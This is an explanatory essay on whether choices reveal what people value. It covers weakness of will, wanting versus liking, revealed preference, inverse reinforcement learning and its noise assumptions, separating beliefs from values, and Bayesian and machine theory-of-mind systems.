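Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who imagines that he has been working all morning and longs for a walk in the country. A note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, and Gosling reluctantly goes to visit him. Gosling most wanted to visit the man in the behavioural sense, since he freely chose to, but in the other sense he didn't want to at all.

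The two senses of "desire" also need different measures of strength. In the behavioural sense, a person's strongest desire is for whatever she would choose from all the options, her next strongest is for what she would choose if that one weren't available, and so on. This gives an order of preference but perhaps nothing more. A genuine attraction is stronger the more the thing appeals to her, and her choices needn't reflect that.

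Heathwood's distinction lets us test Davidson's principles. If "wants more" has the behavioural sense, the first principle is close to a definition, and the runner is a counterexample to the second principle. If it means "is more attracted to", Gosling is a counterexample to both, because he judged the visit better and made it, although the walk attracted him more. So the strong version fails in either sense if akrasia is possible, and in the attraction sense it fails even for people with excellent self-control.

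Heathwood is concerned with well-being, and he thinks only genuine attractions bear on how well a person's life goes. If Heathwood is right, an observer who recorded Gosling's choice would learn what Gosling was prepared to do, and probably what he thought he should do, but not what would have made his afternoon go well.

### Half-hearted action

Kirwin defends Socrates' view that nobody does wrong with both full knowledge and full agency. She accepts that people do what they think is worse, and that they could stop if they chose, but argues that such actions are intentional only in a qualified sense.

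Kirwin's argument uses Anscombe's question "Why?" If someone asks the runner why she is still in bed, she can say that it is warm. But she also thinks the warmth isn't worth staying in bed for, so the other person can ask again why she is still there, and she can only repeat her first answer. She may even ask herself the question, with the exasperation she would show someone else. Kirwin takes this as a sign that the runner is partly alienated from what she is doing. Kirwin thinks a person's understanding of her own action helps to make it intentional, so an action that baffles the person doing it is defective as an intentional action.

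This is a good description of someone who finishes a dessert she has stopped enjoying. It fits Austin less well, since he seems to have been quite at ease taking his second helping of ice cream. Kirwin could say that he didn't really think it was worse to take two, but then she would be close to Hare's position.

If Kirwin is right, observers should give akratic actions less weight as evidence of what people value. But staying in bed looks the same whether the runner does it wholeheartedly or half-heartedly, so observers would have to ask the runner or watch for signs of reluctance, such as groaning.

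### Snacks and gyms

An observer could also doubt that the runner ever acted against her judgement. Perhaps she thought at five o'clock that bed was better, and had changed her mind by nine. Tenenbaum takes this possibility seriously. The psychologist George Ainslie holds that people discount future rewards in a way that can reverse their preferences as a reward gets close. On Tuesday a man may prefer being sober next Monday to drinking on Sunday, but then prefer the drink as he walks into the bar. His judgements may change along with his preferences.

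Tenenbaum replies with the case of a divorce lawyer at a party who tells a salacious story about a client. The lawyer knows this is unfair to the client and could end his career, and he has often resisted the temptation before. He regrets it as soon as he finishes. If he changed his mind, he gave up a well-supported judgement for reasons he knew to be bad, then returned to it moments later without learning anything new. This would be at least as irrational as akrasia, and it is a more complicated explanation.

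This seems right for the lawyer. But it depends on knowing that his judgement was stable, that he had good grounds for it, and that he went back to it immediately. The best-known experiments on changing choices don't provide this information.

In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked employees in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week from a selection of healthy ones, such as apples, and unhealthy ones, such as chocolate bars. A week later, the experimenters let them choose again. About half had chosen an unhealthy snack in advance, but roughly four in five chose one on the day. People also chose unhealthy snacks more often when the snack was due at a time of day when they expected to be hungry.

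If people had chosen at random, they would have switched about equally in both directions. So the experiment is good evidence that people choose differently when a snack is within reach, which economists model as present bias. But it isn't evidence that anyone who took the chocolate thought the apple would be better, because the experimenters recorded only people's choices, not their judgements. Someone who fancied chocolate at that moment may sincerely have thought it was the better snack. Which of the two choices should count is a separate question.

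Richard Holton thinks that what people ordinarily call weakness of will is giving up a resolution too easily, regardless of what they judge best at the time. By a resolution he means an intention formed in order to resist later temptation. Ticking "apple" for next week needn't be a resolution, so the snack eaters may not count as weak-willed even by this standard.

Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, found a similar pattern in two grocery delivery programmes. Customers chose food in advance and could change their order when it arrived, and many did. The researchers also offered customers the chance to commit to their advance choices, and about half did. This strengthens the earlier result, because a person who gives up the chance to change her order presumably expects to choose in a way she now disapproves of. However, the people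 who changed their orders most were less likely to commit. Committing also shows only what a person thinks in advance, not what she will think when the food arrives.

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members with a monthly contract paid more than $70 a month and went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Choosing the contract over the pass cost them about $600 on average over their membership. Those who cancelled typically did so more than two months after their last visit.

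The economists' main explanation is that members were overconfident about how often they would go or how promptly they would cancel, which would be a mistake of fact. In a separate survey, gym members predicted more than twice as many visits as members actually made. Some members may also have chosen the monthly contract so that each visit would cost nothing extra and they would have one less excuse not to go.

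We can't tell from either explanation what a member thought on an evening she stayed home. She may have thought that she ought to go, or that she had earned a rest. An observer who saw only her contract would infer that she valued exercise highly, while one who saw only her attendance records would infer that she hardly valued it.

One way to test for weakness of will is to offer people contracts that penalise them for staying away from the gym. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera et al., 2022) reports an experiment that did this with 1,248 gym members. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go *less* often, and it is hard to see how one person could need both. The paper concludes that people valued the contracts somewhat erratically, so accepting one is weaker evidence of a struggle with temptation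 than it appears to be.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has studied a different separation, between wanting a reward and liking it. His group measures liking in rats by their facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. The group measures wanting by how eagerly an animal approaches a reward or how hard it works for one.

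In one series of experiments, Berridge, Terry Robinson and their colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the reward areas of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding, but they still licked their lips when sugar reached their tongues. Mice with unusually high dopamine ran to a sweet reward faster and with fewer distractions than normal mice, but their faces showed no greater liking for it.

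Berridge went further with another colleague, Mike Robinson, in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). Rats learned that when a metal lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they shrank from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, though they had never liked the salt water when they tasted it.

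These experiments show that rodents' brains can produce wanting without a matching amount of liking. They don't show anyone wanting what she judges to be bad, because rats presumably make no such judgements and liking isn't the same as valuing. Gosling, for example, valued visiting his acquaintance but didn't expect to like it.

A theory of addiction that Berridge developed with Terry Robinson makes the findings matter more for people. They propose that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive, so that addicts may want a drug more and more while liking it no more than before, or less. The human evidence is less clear. In *Measuring Wanting and Liking from Animals to Humans*, Eva Pool and colleagues (2016) noted that experiments on people had given contradictory results. They suggested this was partly because some researchers measured wanting by asking people how pleasant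 they expected a reward to be, which is closer to liking. Lee Hogarth (2020) reviewed research on animals and people and argued that addiction is driven mainly by the high value people place on a drug, especially when they are distressed. If Hogarth is right, many addicts are more like Jimmy with his mousse than like the squash player.

Philosophers disagree about whether addiction is a form of akrasia. Nick Heather thinks it is, because addicts repeatedly act against both their present judgement and their earlier resolutions. Edmund Henden thinks it isn't, partly because addicts may keep taking a drug that gives them no pleasure, which is unlike giving in to temptation.

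An addict of Henden's kind, who neither enjoys the drug nor thinks it worth taking, would be a strong counterexample to the view that people want most what they judge best. She might even be a counterexample to the weak version, unless the good she sees in the drug is relief from the craving. But Watson points out that wanting relief from a desire gives a person a reason to get rid of it, and satisfying it is only one way to do that. If this addict could take a pill that ended the craving, she might never take the drug again, and nobody could learn this from how often she takes it now.

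## How a reward function is inferred from choices

Economists usually know what people bought, but not what they were thinking. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of the consumer that would need only the purchases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to define preferences in terms of choice and stop referring to mental states. Economists call this approach revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, they say she has revealed a preference for the first.

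### Consistent choices

Suppose a woman picks cake over fruit, fruit over crackers, and cake over crackers. We can give cake a score of 3, fruit 2 and crackers 1, and describe her as always choosing the highest-scoring food on offer. If she had picked crackers over cake, no scores would work, because her choices would form a circle. Da Silva and Bonini, in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, point out that choices can fail to fit a single ordering even when none directly reverses another. In 1967 Sydney Afriat, building on work by Hendrik Houthakker, showed that a finite set of choices fits a single set of scores if and only if it meets a stronger consistency condition, which rules out such circles.

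This result assumes that the woman's preferences stay the same from one choice to the next. If she picks cake on Monday and crackers on Friday, she may have changed her mind. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) explains that this was the economist Murray Rothbard's main objection to the theory. He spoke of "demonstrated" preference instead, because he thought a choice shows only what somebody prefers at that moment.

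The scores also give only the order of the woman's preferences. Scores of 300, 2 and 1 would fit her choices just as well as 3, 2 and 1, so we can't tell how much more she likes cake than the other options.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, thought that even perfectly consistent choices could mislead us about what people want. His *Rational Fools* (1977) tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is upset when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says he would have taken the small one, and the second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got.

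If the first boy had chosen the small apple, an economist would have inferred that he preferred it. His anger suggests that he wanted the large one and would have left it to be polite. Sen uses the term "commitment" for choosing an option that one expects to leave one worse off than another available option. Habit causes a similar problem, since a man who has bought the same sandwich every day for ten years may no longer be comparing it with the alternatives.

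Economists used one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. Sen asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" He proposed that moral judgements need a ranking of rankings, which can describe a person who acts on one ordering while thinking it would be better to act on another. His earlier lecture, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), argued that economists had exaggerated the difficulty of learning about people through introspection and conversation, and underestimated the difficulty of doing so from their behaviour.

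### Decisions over time

Many choices matter mostly because of what they lead to. Researchers usually describe such choices with a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- **States (S)** are the situations a person can be in, such as having cake and fruit in the kitchen.
- **Actions (A)** are the things she can do, such as eating the cake.
- **Transition probabilities (T)** give the chance of each next state. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that she ends up in state s′ if she takes action a in state s.
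- **The reward function (R)** gives a score, R(s, a), to each action in each state.
- **The discount factor (γ)** is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t days from now counts for γᵗ times as much as the same reward today.

The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how she got there.

To compare two actions, we need to add the rewards they lead to later. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

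Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here Σ means the sum over all possible next states, and V(s′) is the value of the best action in state s′.

Suppose cake has a reward of 2, fruit 1 and going without 0. The fruit will be rotten tomorrow, but the cake will keep. If γ is 0.9, eating the cake tonight and nothing tomorrow is worth 2, while eating the fruit tonight and the cake tomorrow is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. So the woman eats the fruit tonight, though she prefers cake. An observer who ignored tomorrow would wrongly infer that she prefers fruit. If γ were 0.4, the second plan would be worth 1.8 and she would eat the cake tonight, even though her tastes were the same.

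### Rewards that make behaviour optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the observed agent behaves optimally and looked for rewards that would make this true. A policy is optimal if, in every state, the action it selects has at least as high a value as any other. If we know the transition probabilities and the discount factor, we can write each of these comparisons as an inequality that the rewards must satisfy.

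The woman ate the fruit and kept the cake. If f is the reward of fruit, c is the reward of cake, and going without has a reward of 0, then her plan was worth f + 0.9c and the alternative was worth c. Her choice was optimal if f is at least 0.1c, so we learn that fruit is worth at least a tenth as much to her as cake. She could still strongly prefer either one.

Worse, a constant reward fits any behaviour whatsoever. Suppose everything the woman could do, including eating nothing, has the same reward k. Over an endless series of days, every policy is then worth

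k + γk + γ²k + … = k / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, this is 10k whether she eats cake, eats fruit or starves. Since all policies tie, whatever she does is optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward function trivial if it gives every policy the same value, which describes somebody who doesn't care what happens.

Ng and Russell chose rewards that make the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the constant reward, under which all policies do equally well. They called their method a heuristic, which seems right, because there is no particular reason to think that people's values are the ones that make their behaviour look most superior to the alternatives.

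### Seventy-three evenings in a hundred

Now suppose the woman can choose between fresh cake and fresh fruit every evening, and what she eats makes no difference to the next day. Over 100 evenings she picks cake 73 times and fruit 27 times. If all her choices were optimal, cake and fruit must be worth exactly the same to her, because otherwise she would always have picked the better one. This conclusion is odd, because she picked cake almost three times as often as fruit.

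Most later methods avoid it by assuming noisy rationality, often called Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

probability of a = exp(Q(s, a) / σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / σ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The noise scale, σ, measures how random the woman's choices are. As σ approaches zero, she comes closer to always taking the best option, and as it grows, she comes closer to picking at random.

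We can turn the formula round to get values from choices:

1. Write down the probabilities of cake and fruit. They have the same denominator.
2. Divide one by the other. The denominators cancel, leaving P(cake) / P(fruit) = exp((Q(cake) − Q(fruit)) / σ).
3. Take the natural logarithm of both sides, so that ln(P(cake) / P(fruit)) = (Q(cake) − Q(fruit)) / σ.
4. Multiply by σ to get the difference in value.

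For the woman, 73 divided by 27 is about 2.7, and its logarithm is 0.99. If σ is 1, cake is worth about 1 unit more to her than fruit. If σ is 2, it is worth about 2 units more. The same calculation for other records gives:

| Evenings with cake, out of 100 | Difference in value if σ = 1 | Difference in value if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 73 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 88 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 99 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

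The table has no row for 100 evenings, because the logarithm would be infinite. We can say how much more the woman values cake only because she sometimes picks fruit. If she never did, we could infer only that she ranks cake above fruit, as in revealed preference.

We can't determine σ from her record, because a mild preference with fairly reliable choices could produce the same record as a strong preference with erratic ones. Researchers often set σ to 1, which amounts to choosing a unit of measurement. We can still compare differences, provided σ is the same for all of them. If she also picks fruit over crackers on 88 evenings in 100, the second difference is twice the first, whatever σ is. The formula then predicts that she will pick cake over crackers about 95 times in 100, which we could check.

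A hundred evenings is also a fairly small sample. With σ at 1, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference between cake and fruit runs from about 0.6 to 1.4.

We infer a difference in value, which equals the difference in reward only because her choice doesn't affect the next day. If eating the cake tonight also lowered tomorrow's discounted value by half a unit, its reward tonight would have to be 1.5 units higher than the other option's to produce the same record of choices.

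With millions of states, nobody can work this out from a table of percentages. Researchers usually describe each action by a few features, such as the distance and steepness of a road, and estimate the weight a person gives to each. They guess the weights, calculate what a noisily rational person with those weights would do, and compare the result with what people did. If real drivers climb fewer hills than calculated, the researchers increase the penalty for steepness and try again. Rawat and Rust show that this procedure ends at the weights that make the observed choices most probable. They report that Brian Ziebart and colleagues used such a method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had set aside for testing.

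In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir combined noisy choice with prior knowledge. Their method first assigns a probability to each possible reward function, which can be very low for one that rewards drinking petrol. It then updates these probabilities using the person's actions.

### Two routes to one formula

Economists were using this formula before inverse reinforcement learning existed. Daniel McFadden applied it to single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. They assumed that people always choose what is best for them, but that an observer can't see everything that matters to them. One evening, the woman may have had a large lunch or be expecting a guest who brings cake. So her reward for each option has a part the observer can model and a part that looks random. If the random parts follow the extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell-shaped curve, the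 formula gives exactly the chance that she chooses cake.

Ziebart and colleagues, working in machine learning, started from the fact that many policies fit the same data. They proposed choosing the one with the most entropy, a measure of randomness, among those that match people's average behaviour, so as to assume nothing about people beyond what is needed to match the data. This policy has the same form as the economists' one. Rawat and Rust explain that this is because a bonus for randomness, added to the reward, equals the average of the hidden rewards that an economist would say the person was getting.

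The formula is the same in each case, but the explanation for the 27 evenings with fruit differs. According to the economists, fruit was the better choice for her on those evenings. Ramachandran and Amir treat them as errors. In the entropy version, the woman acts as if she valued variety in her choices for its own sake, and Rawat and Rust say it isn't clear why anybody would. They mention a more plausible interpretation by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which people choose imperfectly because finding out about their options takes time and effort. Skalse and Abate suggest another reason for a bias towards randomness. People who know they make mistakes may avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin. For example, a traveller might take a slower direct train because she could miss a connection on the faster route.

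The record of 73 and 27 doesn't show whether fruit really was better on those evenings or whether the woman was making mistakes. Someone who wants to help her therefore can't tell from it whether making sure she always had cake would do her a favour or a disservice.

### Routes on Google Maps

The study of 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of the app's suggested routes by 16–24%, according to Rawat and Rust.

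In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) treated the world's roads as a decision process with 200 million states, where each state is a stretch of road and each action is a turn. Every stretch has a negative reward, and the trip ends at the destination. They inferred the rewards from trips people made over two weeks with the app's navigation switched on. The largest model had 360 million adjustable numbers, most of them attached to individual stretches of road.

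A driver makes different turns when her destination changes, but her dislike of hills stays the same. By inferring drivers' preferences instead of training a program to copy their turns, the researchers could suggest a route to any destination.

Barnes and colleagues measured "route quality" by counting a suggestion as correct only if it exactly matched the route somebody had taken. For car journeys worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from about 43% with hand-tuned costs to about 50%. This is good evidence that the method predicts what drivers do, but weaker evidence about what they value, especially as many of them were presumably following a route that Google had already suggested.

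One of the corrections shows that an inferred reward may not reflect what people value. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a road in Nottingham with a large gate across it. Google's data marked the road as private property, so the app sent people on a long detour. But the gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly used the road. The method gave that stretch a large positive reward, which cancelled out the error in Google's map and did not mean that drivers especially liked the road.

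Barnes and colleagues also tested different assumptions about how people plan. The most accurate version assumed that drivers choose noisily among all the routes for about the next ten steps, and expect to take the best route from there. They suggest that people may plan this way, in detail nearby and roughly further ahead. But this version was less than half a percentage point more accurate than the next-best method, so it is only weak evidence for that idea.

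### What the formula assumes about people

If the guise of the good is true, a natural interpretation is that the reward represents how good something seems to the person, and that the better an option seems overall, the more likely she is to choose it.

This reading requires something like the strong version of the thesis, that people want most what they judge best. The formula relaxes this slightly, because the woman can choose the worse option on any given evening. But for any positive σ, the option she picks more often gets the higher score.

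So the formula allows for occasional but not regular weakness of will. If the runner thinks it better to get up but stays in bed six mornings out of seven, then with σ = 1 the inferred reward is 1.8 units higher for staying in bed than for running. Present bias could easily produce this pattern.

The formula also implies that serious mistakes are rare. If somebody thinks one option is 5 units better than another and σ is 1, they will choose the worse one less than 1% of the time. Although this seems reasonable for a shopper who might grab the wrong jar but wouldn't buy the wrong house, it seems wrong for a man who believes that drinking will end his marriage and drinks most nights anyway.

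The formula also gives wrong predictions when two options are nearly identical, even if weakness of will plays no part. Suppose somebody puts a second, identical cake on the table. The formula gives the two cakes the same probability and keeps the ratio of each to fruit at 73 to 27. It therefore predicts that the woman will choose fruit on only about 16 evenings in 100 instead of 27, though fruit is no less appealing than before. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after an example in which half of a city's buses are painted a new colour and the formula wrongly predicts that fewer people will drive.

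Economists can use the formula without believing that people choose what seems good to them. Hausman (2012) quotes Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer as saying that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. On this view, the runner's high score for staying in bed only records that she usually stays there. She can't object that the score misrepresents her values, because it isn't about them. Hausman rejects this view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most economists never went as far as Samuelson. A psychological interpretation of preference now seems to be more common.

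It is also hard to stick to the purely descriptive view when giving advice. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues. The country has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The economists inferred people's preferences from the cars they owned and traded, and calculated that lower taxes on new cars and higher taxes on petrol would make most Danes better off. If the numbers only summarise choices, "better off" can mean only that people would get more of what they tend to choose. In this sense, a man who keeps buying bigger cars than he thinks sensible would be better off with a bigger one.

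## Separating what people believe from what they value

A Dane who buys a big car presumably knows what he is buying, but the man who mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin doesn't know what he is choosing, so we can't infer his values directly from his choices.

Suppose he can have either the bottle or a glass of water, and he takes the bottle 90% of the time. (Somebody always stops him before he tastes it, so he never learns what is inside.) If the noise scale is 1 and water is worth 0 to him, the formula for noisy choice puts the bottle's expected worth at ln(90/10), or about 2.2. This is how good the bottle looks to him. It depends on what gin and petrol are each worth to him, and on q, the probability he gives to its being gin:

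q × u(gin) + (1 − q) × u(petrol) = 2.2

This is one equation with three unknowns, so it has many solutions. Here are three of them:

| His probability that it is gin (q) | Worth of petrol | Worth of gin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | anything |
| 0.95 | −10 | about 2.8 |
| 0.8 | −10 | about 5.2 |

In the top row he knows that the bottle contains petrol, and he likes petrol. In the other two rows he hates petrol but thinks the bottle probably contains gin. If he is 95% sure that it's gin, he needs to like gin only moderately to take the bottle, but if he is only 80% sure, he must want gin badly. Under all three descriptions he takes the bottle 90% of the time, so we could watch him choose between this bottle and water for years without learning which description is true.

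We could learn more about his beliefs and values by giving him different choices. If we told him the bottle contained petrol and he believed us, he would still take it 90% of the time if he likes petrol, but only about once in 22,000 evenings if he values it at −10. We could also offer him sealed gin from a shop. If he chose it over water 94% of the time, gin would be worth about 2.8 to him. Then, if we assume only that he likes petrol no better than water, he must have thought it at least 80% likely that the original bottle contained gin.

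### Correct beliefs and known rewards

Economists usually solve the problem by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, an assumption they call rational expectations. If the probabilities people assign to events match the real ones, a researcher can estimate what people believe by recording how things turn out. This seems reasonable for someone who has driven to work by the same road for years. But the man's bottle contains petrol, so the assumption sets q to 0, and the researcher wrongly concludes that he likes drinking petrol.

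Without some such assumption, an observer has far too little data. Suppose a person faces ten situations with three possible actions in each. A complete record of how often she takes each action gives us 20 independent numbers, because the three frequencies in each situation must add up to 1. Her beliefs about which of the ten situations each action leads to could take 270 numbers to describe, before we even get to her values. Rawat and Rust make the same kind of comparison for the general case, and survey what else an observer would need to know. In each of these cases, the researcher also has to fix the noise scale:

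- **Beliefs, the discount factor and an anchor.** The observer can work out all the rewards if people's beliefs are correct, their discount factor is known, and in every situation there is one action whose reward is known.
- **Beliefs, the discount factor and a simple formula.** Instead of an anchor, the observer can assume that rewards depend on a few features, such as the length and steepness of a road, and estimate a weight for each.
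- **Two environments.** If the same actions have sufficiently different consequences in two places, and people understand both, their choices determine the rewards up to a constant.
- **The rewards.** If the observer already knows the rewards, choices can reveal beliefs instead, though usually only with further restrictions on what people might believe.

In the petrol example, water was the anchor because we set its worth at 0. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments, in which the anchor was stopping. Readers can always stop, and the researchers set the reward for stopping at 0. This let them separate how much readers enjoyed an episode from how much they looked forward to later ones.

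A wrong anchor can distort the inferred values without anyone noticing, because the model may still fit the choices perfectly. If the man is thirstier in summer, water is worth more to him then. An observer who set the value of water at 0 all year would conclude that he likes gin less in summer.

Economists can also ask people what they expect, as Charles Manski has long urged. If the man said he was 95% sure that the bottle held gin, and we believed him, we would have one fewer unknown. We still couldn't tell how much he liked gin without knowing how much he disliked petrol, but we could rule out the explanation that he knew he was drinking petrol and liked it.

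### Where to serve

Professional tennis players want to win, so tennis is a good setting in which to treat the reward as known and infer the beliefs. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, used records of whether professionals served to the receiver's left, right or body. If both players mix their play optimally, every direction should give the server the same chance of winning, because otherwise he could do better by serving more often in the best direction.

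For most of the elite players the economists studied, the chances of winning were not equal across serve directions. They calculated that Rafael Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing the best direction for each serve. They don't recommend this strategy, because the calculation assumes that Djokovic wouldn't notice the change and adapt. The gain is large partly because small advantages add up over a game. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games instead of 50%.

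To find out why the players chose badly, Anderson and colleagues compared three models, in which the server thinks ahead to the end of the serve, the point or the whole game. For each model, they worked out what the players would have to believe about their chances for their serves to make sense. The model in which the server thinks ahead to the end of the point usually fitted best. Under that model, the players' serves were close to the best response to their inferred beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. So they mostly blame the players' beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, rather than an inability to work out what to do.

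This is good evidence that even experts with millions of dollars at stake can have false beliefs about their own work, which is a problem for anyone who assumes rational expectations. But the beliefs we infer depend on what we think the players are trying to do. If we assumed that they plan the whole game, we would infer from the same serves that they are too pessimistic about their chances. A player who is protecting a sore shoulder, or who dreads double-faulting on television, could also lose games because of how he serves without having any false beliefs.

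### Inferring beliefs and desires together

People usually have to infer both what others believe and what they want. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who walks across campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. (This Tenenbaum is a cognitive scientist, not the philosopher who defends the guise of the good.) Harold probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But perhaps he was almost sure it was closed and needed the book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the returns box.

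Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to explain what people do by what they believe and want. The Bayesian version treats this as a calculation. The observer lists possible combinations of beliefs and desires, and works out how likely each would make the person's behaviour. She then multiplies this by how likely the combination was to begin with:

P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

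The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right comes from a model of planning, so the method runs planning backwards.

Suppose that one man in a million likes petrol and knows that he has a bottle of it, while one in a thousand likes gin and has mistaken petrol for it. Both would take the bottle 90% of the time, so when we see somebody take it, a mistake is still a thousand times more likely than a taste for petrol. His choice makes it very unlikely that he knows it is petrol and hates it, but to decide between the other two explanations we have to rely on what we already knew about people.

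What he does next could help show whether he is mistaken. If he sniffs the glass and drinks anyway, and only one in a hundred mistaken men would do that, the odds in favour of a mistake fall from 1,000 to 1 to about 11 to 1. So it matters what he could smell or see when he acted.

Chris Baker and his colleagues tested the idea with food trucks. In their animations, a student leaves his office to look for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck was behind the building, although it never appears.

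In the 2011 experiment, 16 people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find behind the building. The correlation between their average ratings and the model's inferences was 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reports similar correlations across 73 scenarios, 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version of the model in which the student always knows where the trucks are, the correlations were only 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs. So a model that leaves out false beliefs is also worse at inferring what somebody wants.

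Beliefs seem to be harder to infer than desires. As Baker and colleagues point out, when a woman reaches for a glass, her hand shows which glass she wants, but no movement shows so directly what she thinks is in it. The evidence that people make these inferences by running a model of planning backwards is also weaker for beliefs than for desires. In the 2017 experiment, a simple rule based on the student's movements predicted people's judgements about beliefs almost as well as the full model, with a correlation of 0.77, though it did worse on desires.

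These experiments show how people interpret behaviour, not whether they interpret it correctly. The student was a shape on a screen, so he had no real beliefs to check their interpretations against. The 2017 analysis also left out five animations in which his route made no sense under any combination of beliefs and desires, although real people sometimes take such routes.

If we know what somebody wants, we can use their behaviour to learn about the world. In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues told people which food carts the student preferred but hid the carts from them. People worked out the carts' locations from the student's path, and the model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.91. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, found that people also judge when it is worth learning from others in this way. In a treasure hunt, players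 could take a small penalty to watch a better-informed player, and they mostly stopped watching once they had nothing useful left to learn.

### Machines that infer beliefs

The food-truck models work only because researchers listed every possible belief and desire in advance. Newer systems use language models to propose them. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a few hypotheses about a person's mind and adds more until it is confident of an answer. In one test question, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them while she isn't looking, and she starts arranging them for a customer. The system at first gives a 50% probability that she thinks the roses are fresh, and it has to consider her goal and actions to do better.

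AutoToM averaged about 81% on five sets of such questions, while GPT-4o, the language model it was built on, averaged 63% on its own. On one of these sets, about people searching for things in simulated flats, AutoToM scored 75.5%. A different Bayesian system, described in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), scored 81.3% on that set, and people scored 93%. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so these scores are better evidence that the Bayesian method helped than of what machines can do now.

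Another system learns from where people walk. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who visit 24 places and sometimes wrongly believe that one of the places is closed. The system compares each pedestrian's long-term habits with recent trips. If someone who often went to a café stops going, this is evidence they think it is closed. Users can then change the inferred belief and see where the system predicts the person will go instead.

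This comparison works in the simulation because the pedestrians' tastes never change, but a real person who stops going to a café may no longer like the coffee. Doering and colleagues also trained their system on the pedestrians' true beliefs and desires, which nobody has for real people. They don't claim that behaviour alone would have been enough.

### Mistakes about how things work

The man with the petrol is wrong about what is in a bottle, but people can also be wrong about what their actions do, like a driver who expects the brakes to work on ice as they do on a dry road. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine proposed a way to infer such beliefs. They assumed that a person who seems to act badly may be acting almost optimally given how they think the world works. They first observe the person doing tasks whose goals are known, and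 find the beliefs about how the world works that best explain those actions. They can then use these beliefs to infer what the person wants in a new task.

They tried this with 12 people playing a computer game where they had to land a spacecraft. Most players found the controls difficult. The program inferred how each player thought the spacecraft would respond, and replaced the player's commands with ones that would have the effect the player expected. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less.

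The method depends on knowing the player's goal at the start. If a player had been trying to crash, the program would have wrongly attributed the player's actions to strange beliefs about spacecraft.

### Beliefs about situations nobody has seen

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that we may be unable to predict what an agent will do in a new situation, even if we know what it wants and all its beliefs about familiar situations are correct. The paper is about AI systems, but its reasoning applies equally to an experienced nurse.

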